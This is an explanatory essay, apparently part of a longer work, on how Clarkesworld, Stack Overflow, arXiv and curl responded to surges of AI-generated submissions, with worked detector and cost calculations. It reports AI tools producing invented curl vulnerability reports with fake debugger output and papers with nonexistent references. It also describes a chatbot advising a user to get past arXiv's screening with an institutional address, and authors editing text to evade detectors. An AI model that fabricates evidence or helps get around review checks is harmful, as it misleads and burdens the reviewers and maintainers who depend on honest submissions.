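Clarkesworld takes stories from anyone, and volunteers called slush readers choose which ones the editors should consider. Its editor, Neil Clarke, had long received a few plagiarised stories from people who wanted the payment without the work. In *A Concerning Trend* (2023), Clarke reported that 38% of that February's submissions had led to bans, most of them for AI-written stories. On 20 February more than 50 submissions arrived before noon, and Clarke closed the magazine to new work. In WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023), he says the month's total by then was 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones.

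Clarke considered charging a submission fee but decided that it would exclude too many legitimate authors, according to Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023). He also worried that new barriers would hurt new and international writers most.

The fee rule from earlier shows why a fee might fail here. Suppose a story sells for $600 and a promising newcomer sells one in fifty. Each submission is then worth $12 to the newcomer, who would not pay more than that. A $1 fee would deter someone who submits AI stories with almost no chance of selling them, but only if they knew their odds. Clarke blamed much of the flood on websites and channels that promote writing as easy money. If their followers expect to sell one story in ten, they would value each submission at $60, and any fee high enough to stop them would also stop the newcomer.

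Clarke changed the submission software instead. MetaStellar's *Clarkesworld swamped by AI spam, temporary stops accepting submissions* reports that he thought the magazine would probably have to close again. It has since coped with much larger surges. An automated check, which Clarke wrote and keeps secret, now sends suspicious stories to a separate queue that only he reads, and the slush readers see the rest. This doesn't save time overall and has added a great deal to Clarke's work, but a surge of AI stories no longer buries the human ones.

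Clarke bans an author when certain that a story is AI-written or plagiarised. If 99% sure, Clarke rejects the story and marks the author's future submissions for closer attention. Stories that the software has wrongly flagged go back to the main queue, and the magazine has published some of them. The false positive delayed these stories by between a few hours and two weeks, whereas on Stack Overflow in early 2023 it could lead to a month's suspension.

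In *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (2026), Clarke counts 14,805 submissions for the year, excluding those that led to bans. That was about 130 more a month than in 2024, and the number of suspicious stories that Clarke rejected without a ban rose by about the same amount. Clarke says none of these stories would have reached the second round, which only 1.2% of submissions reached. Some of their writers may not have used AI, but Clarke cannot tell which. Partly generated stories, which are harder to identify, are also replacing fully generated ones.

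### How often an accusation is right

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts it flags as AI-written. A community that wants to punish people needs to know instead what share of flagged texts are AI-written, which also depends on how common AI text is.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written submissions and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 submissions are AI-written, it flags 90 of those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so 48% of the 189 flags are right. If 40% of submissions are AI-written, close to Clarkesworld's share when it closed, it flags 3,600 AI texts and 60 human ones, so 98% of the flags are right. The table repeats the calculation for a false-positive rate of 0.01% and for the 32% rate that Stack Exchange measured in 2023.

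| False-positive rate | Flags that are right if 1% of texts are AI-written | Flags that are right if 40% of texts are AI-written |
|---|---:|---:|
| 32% | 2.8% | 65% |
| 1% | 48% | 98.4% |
| 0.01% | 98.9% | 99.98% |

In its instruction to moderators, Stack Exchange confused the share of human posts that get flagged with the share of flagged posts that are human. It estimated that moderators would flag about half of all human posts if they acted on a flag from either of two detectors, and concluded that half of the flagged posts could be human. With the same 90% catch rate for AI-written posts, about 45% of flagged posts would be human if AI wrote 40% of all posts, and 98% if it wrote 1%.

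A ban that deters most AI use can therefore make the remaining accusations less reliable, because human texts then make up a larger share of those flagged. People who post often are also more likely to be falsely flagged at some point. At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who writes 200 answers a year has an 87% chance of at least one false flag, if errors are independent. At 0.01%, the chance is 2%. Stack Exchange raised the possibility that errors are correlated, so that a detector that misjudges one of a person's answers is more likely to misjudge the others. If so, the false flags would fall on fewer people, and those people would look like repeat offenders.

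Detectors have improved much since 2023. *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, a June 2026 post by Jessica on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reports that Pangram, the leading detector, had a false-positive rate of about 1 in 10,000 in the company's own audits. An outside audit found almost no false positives on medium and long passages. This is encouraging for Clarkesworld, which receives whole stories, but less so for Stack Overflow, where many answers are only a few lines long.

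A detector with a low overall rate of false accusations can also have a high rate for one group. If a fifth of human writers use a second language and a detector wrongly flags 5% of their work and nobody else's, its overall rate is 1%, but everyone it falsely accuses is a second-language writer. In 2023 Stack Exchange cited research in which detectors misclassified 45 to 80% of non-native speakers' writing. The newer figures Jessica cites are far better overall but don't include a separate rate for non-native speakers.

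They also don't show how well Pangram catches text edited to avoid detection. Suppose such editing halves the detector's catch rate to 45%. In the example where 1% of submissions are AI-written and the false-positive rate is 1%, the share of flags that are correct falls from 48% to 31%. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it falls only from 98.9% to 97.8%. Flags from a detector with so few false positives remain safe to act on, but the detector misses more AI text.

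As with a journal's automated checks, anyone who can run a detector can revise a text until it passes. Clarke noted in 2023 that one company sold detection and also offered authors a tool to avoid it. Clarkesworld's private check is harder to prepare for because authors cannot test their stories against it, although Clarke has to change it regularly as the patterns shift.

### AI use and bad work

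Even a perfect detector shows only that AI wrote the text, not whether the person who submitted it worked out the ideas and checked every sentence or just pasted in the first output. Jessica illustrates this with a conference where 40% of authors do their own thinking and writing, 40% leave much of both to AI, and 20% have their own ideas but let AI write them up. A nearly perfect detector flags the last two groups, so about two-thirds of the flagged papers come from careless authors and one-third from careful ones.

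Whether to reject every flagged paper then depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as passing an unacceptable one. Of 60 flagged papers, 20 are acceptable papers by careful authors and 40 are unacceptable, so rejecting them all and passing them all each produce a loss of 40 units. If careful AI users made up 25% of authors instead of 20%, with fewer people writing unaided, the conference would do better not to reject papers on the flag alone.

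These shares are guesses, as Jessica says, and careful use may become more common as people learn to work with AI. The calculation also assumes that reviewers cannot check the flagged papers further. In 2026, the position-paper track at NeurIPS rejected the 18% of submissions that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated, and asked those who had submitted another 13% how they had used AI. Its call for papers had required humans to write most of the text, so it was enforcing a rule about authorship as well as trying to save reviewers' time.

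Clarkesworld's rule is also about authorship. The magazine refuses stories that anyone has "translated, written, developed, or assisted" with AI, so a perfect detector would enforce the rule exactly. When people ask why he does not judge AI stories on their merits, Clarke answers that they are nowhere near good enough, and that the magazine does not publish mysteries or romances either. The second reason would still hold if AI stories became excellent. Stack Overflow banned AI answers mainly because they were often wrong, but a perfect detector would also remove correct answers that a programmer had tested.

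### Whether an unenforceable ban still helps

Even if nobody can enforce a ban, it might still help honest contributors understand what the community expects and let reviewers refuse AI text without arguing about its quality.

By August 2023, Stack Overflow's moderators had found that a significant share of the people they had warned or suspended did not know about the ban, so better notice might have prevented some violations. That September, Stack Overflow (2023) began testing a banner about the policy, which people saw as they wrote answers. Stack Exchange reported that the banner had no significant effect on the answer rate. This suggests that it did not discourage many contributors, but it doesn't show whether people obeyed the ban, because someone who switched from AI to writing by hand would still post an answer.

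More promisingly, *Unraveling the Impact* found that answers were longer and better liked after the ban. However, moderators were suspending people at the time, so the finding is not evidence that a ban works without enforcement. Stack Overflow came close to having an unenforced ban in June and July 2023, when moderators could act only if a user admitted to posting AI-generated text. Many of its most active volunteers stopped work in protest, though older grievances also contributed.

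Clarkesworld requires authors to tick a box declaring that they used no AI, yet it has banned thousands of people for submitting generated work. A declaration has little effect on someone who only wants the payment. It may deter more conscientious writers from submitting AI work, but the AI work that still arrives can then be worse on average.

The second benefit depends on how free reviewers already are to reject work. Clarke can simply reject a doubtful story, because the magazine turns down about 99% of submissions anyway and owes nobody an explanation. Stack Overflow's moderators remove posts that are already public and suspend people who may have contributed for years, so they need reasons they can defend if someone complains. They still faced arguments over the ban, and deleted more than 300 comments from the page announcing it before locking the page to further comments.

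A community could instead adopt a norm against carelessness. Sethi (2026), in *Generative AI and the era of increased gatekeeping*, describes a possible future in which submitting unchecked AI work ruins a person's reputation. On Stack Overflow, a moderator could enforce that norm by asking someone to explain an answer or show that the code runs, without having to prove who wrote it. The moderator would still spend time on the reply, which the contributor could also have an AI write.

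## arXiv: from refusing whole categories to limiting each author

arXiv is the largest server for preprints, the papers that researchers share before peer review. Paul Ginsparg, a physicist, built it in 1991, and it now holds nearly 3 million manuscripts, mainly in computer science, physics and mathematics. Unlike Stack Overflow and Clarkesworld, arXiv lets people write with AI, as long as they report significant use and take responsibility for everything in the paper. Its moderators therefore don't have to prove who wrote a text, but they do have to decide which papers to post. In the year from October 2025, arXiv refused two types of computer science paper, made newcomers find a sponsor, began suspending careless authors and limited everyone to two submissions a month.

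### What the moderators check

Moderators are volunteer experts who check that a paper suits the subject area, might interest researchers and has the form of scholarly work, with proper sections, figures and references. They do not referee it, so a paper with serious mistakes can pass. In an interview with Singh (2025), Ginsparg calls the process a "one look approximation to peer review". A moderator who knew the field would skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day and could often spot an author unaware of earlier work.

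AI has made that quick look less reliable. Ginsparg says that the abstract and even single paragraphs of an AI-written paper can seem reasonable, and that the gaps appear only when someone tries to follow the argument. Good prose used to be a sign of good work, and he thinks it could now be a sign of worse work.

Suppose, in the formula for reviewer hours, that a look takes three minutes instead of an hour and is as accurate as the full review in the earlier example, accepting 90% of good papers and 10% of bad ones. With the other values unchanged, the break-even share is 5.5%. If fluent writing leads moderators to accept 30% of bad papers, the break-even share rises to 14.5%. Nearly all of the added loss comes from readers wasting time on the bad papers that get through.

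Monthly submissions to arXiv have also grown, from 20,569 in September 2024 to about 26,000 a year later and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of its cap, that the September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Rejection rates have risen since 2023. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the number of papers held back for a closer look has risen even faster.

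### Refusing reviews and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped taking review articles, which summarise existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. arXiv announced this in *Attention Authors* (2025) as a change in moderation practice. According to The Decoder, arXiv had never officially accepted either type, but moderators had let them in at their discretion.

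A moderator can often recognise a review from its title and abstract, so the rule is quick to enforce. Like the medical publishers' rules on NHANES studies, it gives authors no reason to hide their use of AI. But it leaves journal and conference referees, who are already overloaded, to judge quality. Researchers who write a good review also lose the early release that preprint servers exist to provide.

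arXiv published no figures to support the rule. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, supplied some by analysing papers posted between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to separate reviews and position papers from other papers, based on titles and abstracts. On papers they had labelled by hand, the model scored 92% on a measure that penalises both missed reviews and false alarms. They then estimated AI use in two ways. The Pangram detector judged each text separately, while a method called Alpha estimated the AI share of a whole group of papers from how often certain adjectives appeared.

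To check for false positives, Elazar and Antoniak ran both methods on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, before AI writing was common. Pangram flagged none of them. Alpha put the AI share at 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other papers, so they corrected its later estimates. Suppose, for example, that Alpha gave 30% for a later group of reviews and missed no AI text. If x is the true share, the false positives come only from the remaining 1 − x, so

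x + 0.131(1 − x) = 0.30,

which makes x about 19%. The table gives the results for computer science papers posted in 2025, with Alpha's figures corrected.

| | Reviews and position papers | Other papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI share, Alpha | 28.2% | 18.9% |
| AI share, Pangram | 43.3% | 23.3% |
| Estimated number written with AI | 4,783 | 26,801 |

Reviews contained more AI text on average than other papers, as arXiv had suggested. But other papers outnumber reviews by roughly ten to one, so reviews made up only about 15% of the AI-written total. Elazar and Antoniak conclude that if the aim is to save moderators' time, arXiv would do better to ban the other papers.

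That conclusion doesn't account for the human-written papers each ban would also refuse. By Pangram's figures, a ban on reviews refuses 76 AI-written papers for every 100 human ones, while a ban on all other papers would refuse 30. By Alpha's, the numbers are 39 and 23. Reviews were therefore the better target, though a small one. These figures don't measure quality, since people also write worthless reviews and some AI-assisted ones are useful.

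The study also covers only papers that arXiv posted, because the researchers could not get data on the ones it rejected. If moderators were already rejecting many AI-written reviews, the rule saved them more time than the posted papers suggest. The reliance on abstracts probably exaggerates AI use, since Pangram flagged only 58% of the papers with flagged abstracts when the researchers ran it on the full text. Reviews still had a higher AI share than other papers.

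The rule affects some fields much more than others. Elazar and Antoniak classed 49.2% of papers in Computers and Society as reviews or position papers, compared with 2.4% in Computer Vision. Among individual topics, the share was 60% for safety research and 34% for education. Papers in these areas often combine argument, literature review and data, so moderators may find them hard to classify. Some authors could avoid the rule by adding a small experiment to a survey.

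arXiv could also defend the rule on the grounds that summaries are the easiest papers for AI to produce. Elazar and Antoniak mention this possibility but doubt that it will remain true as AI systems learn to carry out whole research projects.

### Endorsement of new authors

Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters to an arXiv field have needed an endorsement from an established author in that field. Until then, an email address from a university or research institution was enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Such addresses are a weak credential, since alumni and hospital staff may also have them. Ginsparg told Singh that his son had asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, the chatbot had produced a professional-looking paper with no technical content, suggested arXiv and advised registering with an institutional address.

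Endorsement is a form of vouching by researchers who have posted a certain number of papers in the field in recent years. arXiv expects endorsers to know the newcomer or see the paper, but not to check that the work is correct. They risk little reputation because arXiv keeps endorsements private, although it can withdraw the right to endorse. The rule therefore mainly tests whether a newcomer can find a willing researcher in the field. Authors need endorsement only once per field, so the rule doesn't slow them down after that.

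An independent researcher objected in an *Open Letter* (2026) that the endorsement requirement puts outsiders at a structural disadvantage. In reply to an earlier complaint, arXiv had said it could not make exceptions. The researcher proposed a provisional route for newcomers, with arXiv reviewing their papers internally. That would help people without academic contacts, but arXiv would have to take back the work that endorsement passes to others.

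### Suspending careless authors

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check AI output. His examples, according to 404 Media, include references to nonexistent publications and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from the experiments. After the ban, arXiv would post an author's papers only if a journal or conference had already accepted them.

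arXiv penalizes visible carelessness, regardless of how much of the text is AI-generated. An invented reference is much better evidence than a detector's score because anyone can check whether the publication exists. It also seems to be a sign of other problems. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that arXiv's moderators rejected a disproportionate share of papers with invented references, even though they do not systematically check reference lists.

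The same study estimates that 78.8% of invented references still pass moderation and appear on arXiv. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites an estimate of about 146,932 such references in 2025 across arXiv and three other collections.

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the penalty on this scale. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he points out that staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few cases, authors would have little reason to change.

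The amount of enforcement needed depends on what an author stands to lose. Suppose checking an AI-written draft takes two hours and a suspension would be as bad for the author as losing 200 hours of work. Checking is then worthwhile if it avoids a risk of suspension above 1%. If half of unchecked papers contain an invented reference, moderators notice a fifth of those papers, and arXiv suspends the author in a quarter of the cases they notice, the risk is 2.5%, so even patchy enforcement would deter this author from skipping the check. Someone who wants a single paper for a CV might value future access at only 20 hours, and would check only if the risk exceeded 10%. Endorsement helps here because a suspended author who opens a new account has to find another endorser.

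Careless authors could also find and replace invented references before submitting, as they could with ICLR's check, and moderators would lose a useful warning sign. Sigurðsson says tools for catching AI-generated papers don't stay useful for long because AI changes and authors adapt.

The penalty applies to every listed author who consented to the paper. In an article republished by ScienceAlert, Vitomir Kovanovic of Adelaide University objects that researchers on large teams trust colleagues to handle their own parts, so one person's invented reference could get dozens of others suspended. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that arXiv would let collaborations of thousands identify and discipline the person responsible, and that arXiv might also suspend that person. A paper with ten authors is harder to handle, because a statistician may be unable to judge the references in a biology section.

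Kovanovic also notes that arXiv has no equivalent penalty for illogical arguments or poor evidence. One justification is that this kind of carelessness is easy to prove, while moderators could argue for weeks about whether an argument is sound. Kovanovic proposes that AI check every reference and a person check the ones it flags. This would be gentler on authors, though ICLR's experience with similar software suggests many flagged references would be real.

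Critics called the penalty too harsh for a first offence, particularly because the peer-review requirement seemed permanent. Sigurðsson later described milder terms, saying that suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after a year, and that arXiv requires peer-reviewed work in only some cases and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin supports the penalty as a measure against paper mills, which sell fake or low-quality papers, and notes that authors can appeal.

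### Two submissions a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month. The cap applies across all subjects and counts rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits, according to theHigherGeometer's (2026) summary on the social network Mathstodon. A limit of three active submissions at a time had applied since 2024.

Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how many papers someone could write independently, and moderators would restrict anyone far above it. AI has made that limit uncertain. arXiv calls the cap a "stopgap" while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. It reports an increase in "thin papers of narrow scope", studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written text. Dietterich says in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a relatively small proportion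 of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

Submissions rose anyway, to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily average rose only about 1%. Submissions had grown by an average of 3.7% a month over the previous year. One month's total cannot show how many papers arXiv would have received without the cap.

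If nobody exceeded two papers, the figure implies that at least 21,076 people submitted in October. A cap on each person does not limit the total when more people submit, and it has no effect on someone who sends one bad paper a month. Ginsparg told Singh in 2025 that the surge came mainly from new submitters. If most of them send only one or two papers, the cap will not affect them. It will help much more if Dietterich is right that a few people send a large share of the bad work.

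An invented example shows how few people such a cap might affect. Suppose 1,000 people submit papers in a month, as in the table.

| Papers each person would submit | People | Papers without a cap | Papers with a cap of two |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 150 | 300 | 300 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 80 |
| 14 | 10 | 140 | 20 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,400** | **1,200** |

The cap affects 5% of submitters and removes 14% of papers. At 3.7% growth a month, submissions would return to their previous level in just over four months. The cap could save more than 14% of moderators' time if the ten busiest submitters send the papers that are hardest to judge. It could also save less, because moderators were already restricting the most extreme submitters.

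Co-authors can avoid the cap by dividing submissions among themselves, since it applies only to the person who submits. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this. A laboratory with six members who can submit in its field could post 12 papers a month, while a mathematician who works alone could post two. A student who submits a supervisor's paper has one fewer submission left for other work, but many researchers write far fewer than 24 papers a year and so have submissions to spare.

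arXiv could close this gap by counting every paper on which a person is an author, as ICLR does, but it might then have to refuse a student's paper because a supervisor had joined too many others.

Honest authors who work alone bear most of the burden. Someone who finishes four papers in May and none in June has to hold two of them for a few weeks, which matters if a rival is about to post the same result. Someone who finishes three a month falls behind by one each month, so after a year 12 papers are waiting, and the last will take six months to post. Journals can expect authors to drop their weaker drafts under a cap, but arXiv does not have a fixed number of places to fill, so delaying a sound paper only saves moderators time that month.

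arXiv could reduce this burden by giving authors a place back whenever moderators accept a paper. An author with a 90% acceptance rate could then submit about 20 papers, on average, before losing both places, while one with a 20% rate could submit two or three. But a thin paper can meet arXiv's basic standards, so an author who split one study into ten acceptable papers would get every place back.

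## curl: removing the reward instead of banning AI

curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers, and in *The pressure* (2026) its founder, Daniel Stenberg, puts the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. For almost seven years the project offered strangers money for reports of security flaws. AI then made plausible reports very easy to write, and at the end of January 2026 curl withdrew the money. It did not ban AI. arXiv could not have done the same, because what its authors want is to have their papers posted.

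### The bounty and the work of checking reports

curl began its bug bounty in April 2019, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), using HackerOne, a website that handles reports of vulnerabilities, or security flaws. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, as Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reports from a talk by Stenberg. By July 2025 the programme had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, or about $1,100 each.

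curl's security team consisted of seven experienced maintainers, whose work Stenberg describes in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). One of them usually answered a report within an hour. The team then tested any code the reporter had sent, asked questions and decided whether the problem was a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. This took from hours to several days. For each vulnerability, the team also wrote a patch, determined the affected versions and published an advisory with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.

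In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimates that every report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. Stenberg works on curl full time and could manage despite losing an afternoon, but some of his colleagues might have only three hours a week for the project.

About one in six reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but during 2025 the share fell to one in 20 or 30. Obvious AI junk made up only about 20% of reports in the first half of that year. Many others were poor reports that people could have written, although Stenberg suspected AI had helped with some of them.

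### An invented report

In May 2025 someone reported a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, the latest version of the protocol that carries web pages. The report described the test setup and included code to demonstrate the attack, along with output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program was doing when it crashed. The function that the report blamed did not exist in curl. In the slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg also lists the debugger session, the crash and the contents of the processor's registers as false.

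Searching the code for the function's name would have refuted the report, but only a reader who already suspected that the function didn't exist would start there. The natural first step is to try to reproduce the crash, but a failed attempt proves little because the reporter's computer may be set up differently. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on this report. Asking reporters questions often didn't help either, because many passed them to an AI and sent back its apologies.

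curl tried several remedies before it gave up the bounty. That May it began asking reporters whether they had used AI, and three or four admitted it before people stopped doing so. It banned people who sent slop, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publishing the worst reports to embarrass their senders worked a little. Stenberg also considered a fee that curl would refund for a proper report. He expected it to deter many bad reporters but thought it hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for handling the money.

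In May 2025, a ban on AI would have seemed to lose curl nothing. Stenberg said in a post that month, quoted by OSnews, that the project had not yet received a single valid report made with AI help. But according to the 13 December 2025 issue of his newsletter, *Daniel's week*, all three vulnerabilities then waiting for publication had been found with AI tools. The good reports arrived alongside junk. The team confirmed two of the 27 reports that HackerOne delivered in the three weeks to 27 December, and one report that month ran to 736 lines.

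### After the payments stopped

When the bounty ended, curl also left HackerOne and began taking reports through GitHub, which hosts its code. Reports became less frequent, but slop had already reached the new inbox by 12 February 2026, according to that day's newsletter. The team soon regretted the move because, as Stenberg explains in *curl security moves again* (2026), GitHub gave them no way to publish invalid reports, label slop or discuss a report without the reporter seeing. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without a bounty.

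By April a new report arrived every 20 hours on average, about double the rate of 2025. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the share confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15 to 16%, at least as high as in 2024, and said that slop was no longer a problem. Many more of the remaining reports described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use.

Removing the reward gave people less reason to send junk reports. Suppose someone spent ten minutes with a chatbot and thought the resulting report had a 1% chance of earning $10,000. Its expected value to them would be $100. Without the bounty, their only incentive would be the credit for finding a flaw. Stenberg had doubted that removing the reward would be enough to stop the junk, since many reporters sincerely believed they were helping.

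For every 100 reports curl received in 2025, it received 200 in the same period of 2026, and the genuine share rose from 4% to 15.5%. That means 31 genuine reports where there had been four. If ending the bounty had only driven away junk, there would still have been at most four genuine reports, and their share would have reached 15.5% only if the total had fallen to about 26. Something else must have produced most of the 27 additional genuine reports.

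Better AI tools are the most likely explanation. When Stenberg asked other maintainers in April, people from at least 27 projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they had seen the same change. He called the poll unscientific, but these projects are unlikely to have all cancelled a bounty that winter. Projects could also get large numbers of junk reports without offering money. After Stenberg's talk, an audience member said that reports had risen by 600% at a project that had never offered a bounty.

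Ending the bounty may still explain some of the drop in slop. Within about two months, curl ended the bounty, changed platform twice and began to receive better reports, so its figures cannot separate these effects. They also cannot show how many skilled researchers left because they were no longer paid. In March Stenberg wrote that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward, but researchers who had lost interest would not have written to say so.

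### Stenberg's case against ignoring AI reports

People who object to AI on ethical grounds often tell Stenberg to ignore reports made with it. In his post *ignore the slop* (22 October 2026), he answers that curl had received hundreds of reports over the previous few months and that every one involved AI to some extent. Most were accurate, though much too long. A real flaw endangers users however someone found it, and he thinks pretending otherwise would betray them. curl has no legal duty to fix its flaws, but its reputation depends on fixing them, and some of its maintainers sell support contracts that promise secure releases.

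In the earlier examples, a community that refused agent contributions still had human work to review. At curl that work had disappeared, so a ban that everyone obeyed would have stopped nearly all reports until some researchers went back to searching by hand. It would also have restricted only the people who report flaws while attackers went on using the same tools, which is the danger in Oyama and colleagues' bug-bounty model.

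The value of reading every report depends on how serious the flaws are, and most have been minor. But on 15 September 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a vulnerability found with the company's new scanning service, OSS Scanner. The project would have rejected the report if it had banned AI reports. Stenberg rated the flaw high severity, only the third since 2021 to reach that level, and the team brought the next release forward by two weeks to fix it.

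The security company Aisle provides the best evidence of what careful people can do with AI. Over about a year, its engineers used their AI tools to search curl's code and found 35 vulnerabilities that curl has published, more than any other group or person. In *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026), Stenberg credits the findings to skilled people as well as to the tools. Aisle's employees have also written several dozen changes to curl's code.

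### The 45 claims from Anthropic's scanner

In late October a curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with code to reproduce it and many with a suggested patch. Stenberg (2026) gives the team's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The team confirmed five (11.1%) as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last report was completely wrong because its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

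The scanner had therefore found something that needed fixing in 41 of the 45 cases, but it labelled far too many bugs as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Mythos model had made the same kind of mistake in May, when it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. The team agreed with one, judged another to be an ordinary bug, and found that the other three described behaviour already explained in curl's documentation.

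The 11.1% is not strictly comparable with the 15 to 16% from April because the team raised its standard for calling a flaw a vulnerability in the autumn. It would probably have confirmed more of the 45 under the old standard. Many of the bugs were ones that no user had ever run into. Two weeks after the email, 11 were still waiting for a fix, and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

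### More good reports than the team can handle

An accurate report takes the team longer to handle than an invented one, which they can close once someone recognises it. The team has to understand the problem, judge how serious it is and trace when it entered the code, which takes hours to days per issue according to Stenberg's slides. curl also receives duplicates, as the Linux kernel's security list does. In an example in the slides from the company Contrast Security, an AI scan of a large business program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, sorting through them would have cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

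On one day in May 2026, curl received 18 reports, as many as it used to get in two months. By the end of the month, reports were arriving at more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Stenberg, who was already used to working 50 or more hours a week, worked even longer, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He said the team could have ignored the reports but felt obliged to fix flaws in software it had shipped to every kind of device.

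As Stenberg had announced, curl accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August, except from customers with support contracts. This blanket ban applied whether or not a reporter had used AI, so nobody could get around it by hiding AI use. One person wrote to Stenberg's private address, and he didn't answer. The maintainers rested and reviewed changes they had neglected. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

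The team expected a month's worth of reports when the form reopened, but received only seven in the first week and confirmed one of them. Some researchers may have lost interest or turned to other projects, since Stenberg saw no similar lull in the other security teams he belonged to. Nobody knows whether attackers used the month to exploit flaws that researchers would otherwise have reported. Anthropic reported a serious flaw in September, and the same report in early July would have waited a month for an answer.

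The relief had ended by October, when Stenberg's newsletter described a week in which about ten reports arrived each day and 13 confirmed vulnerabilities were already waiting for publication.

### What the break-even rule implies for curl

The break-even share in the earlier rule depends on the value of a good submission, which nobody has measured for curl. The same rule can be used to calculate how many hours a genuine report must be worth to justify the time spent on review. If the team recognises every genuine report and is never misled by a false one, this value is the time a review takes divided by the confirmed share. The table uses the lowest and highest times from Stenberg's 2025 estimate, and 3.5 hours as a value in between.

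| Reports | Confirmed share | Value needed at 1.5 hours per review | At 3.5 hours | At 12 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before 2025 | 1 in 6 | 9 hours | 21 hours | 72 hours |
| During 2025 | 1 in 25 | 38 hours | 88 hours | 300 hours |
| April 2026 | 15.5% | 10 hours | 23 hours | 77 hours |
| Anthropic's 45 claims | 11.1% | 14 hours | 32 hours | 108 hours |

Only the confirmed shares come from the team's records or from Stenberg's summaries of them. The review times are his rough estimates, the middle one is a guess, and assuming the team makes no mistakes is too generous. Reviews may also take longer now that more reports are accurate, which would make the right-hand column the most realistic for 2026.

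The average bounty of about $1,100 is a crude measure of a vulnerability's value. If an hour of work is worth $50, which is another guess, that equals 22 hours. On the middle estimate, the vulnerabilities found were then worth roughly the hours spent on review before 2025 and again in April 2026, but far less in between. However, the bounty only measures what a sponsor would pay. Fixing even a minor flaw could easily be worth more than 88 hours of work to curl's users as a whole, in which case reading every report was worthwhile for the public even in 2025. But seven people do that work, and most of the users who benefit pay nothing.

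Fixing ordinary bugs also has value. They made up about 43% of reports earlier in 2026 and 80% of Anthropic's claims. If fixing such a bug is worth four hours, the value each vulnerability must have to justify the time spent falls from 23 hours to about 11 for the April reports, and from 32 to about 3 for Anthropic's claims. Anthropic's claims would then be the better use of time, even though a smaller share of them was confirmed. At one hour per bug, the April reports would be better. The two are equal at about two hours, so the comparison depends on how much it matters to fix bugs that no user has encountered.

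The rule also assumes that the team has time for every review worth doing. Suppose Stenberg spends 50 hours a week on reports and six colleagues spend three hours each. That gives the team 68 hours, enough for about 19 reports at 3.5 hours each. Ten reports a day would take 245 hours a week at that rate, and 105 even at 1.5 hours each. The team couldn't read them all, so it would have to choose the most serious ones even if every report were worth reading.

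### Sorting by severity and limiting pull requests

Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled only high- or critical-severity flaws in private. It asks people to report the rest openly on GitHub, where anyone can help judge the problem and write the fix. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg says the team could quickly tell that more than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. In a week with 70 reports, that would leave at most seven to handle fully in private, which would take about 25 hours.

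The other 63 reports would still take about 220 hours. Stenberg acknowledges that making reports public does not reduce the work each one takes, and hopes only that more people will share it. This helps only if people volunteer. Attackers can also read public reports, which gives them somewhat longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix, so curl keeps reports of serious flaws private.

The policy works better without a bounty. When payment rose with severity, reporters had a reason to call every flaw critical, and Stenberg says they did. An unpaid reporter has less to gain by exaggerating, though a serious flaw still brings more prestige. Anthropic's scanner rated 44 of its 45 claims low severity.

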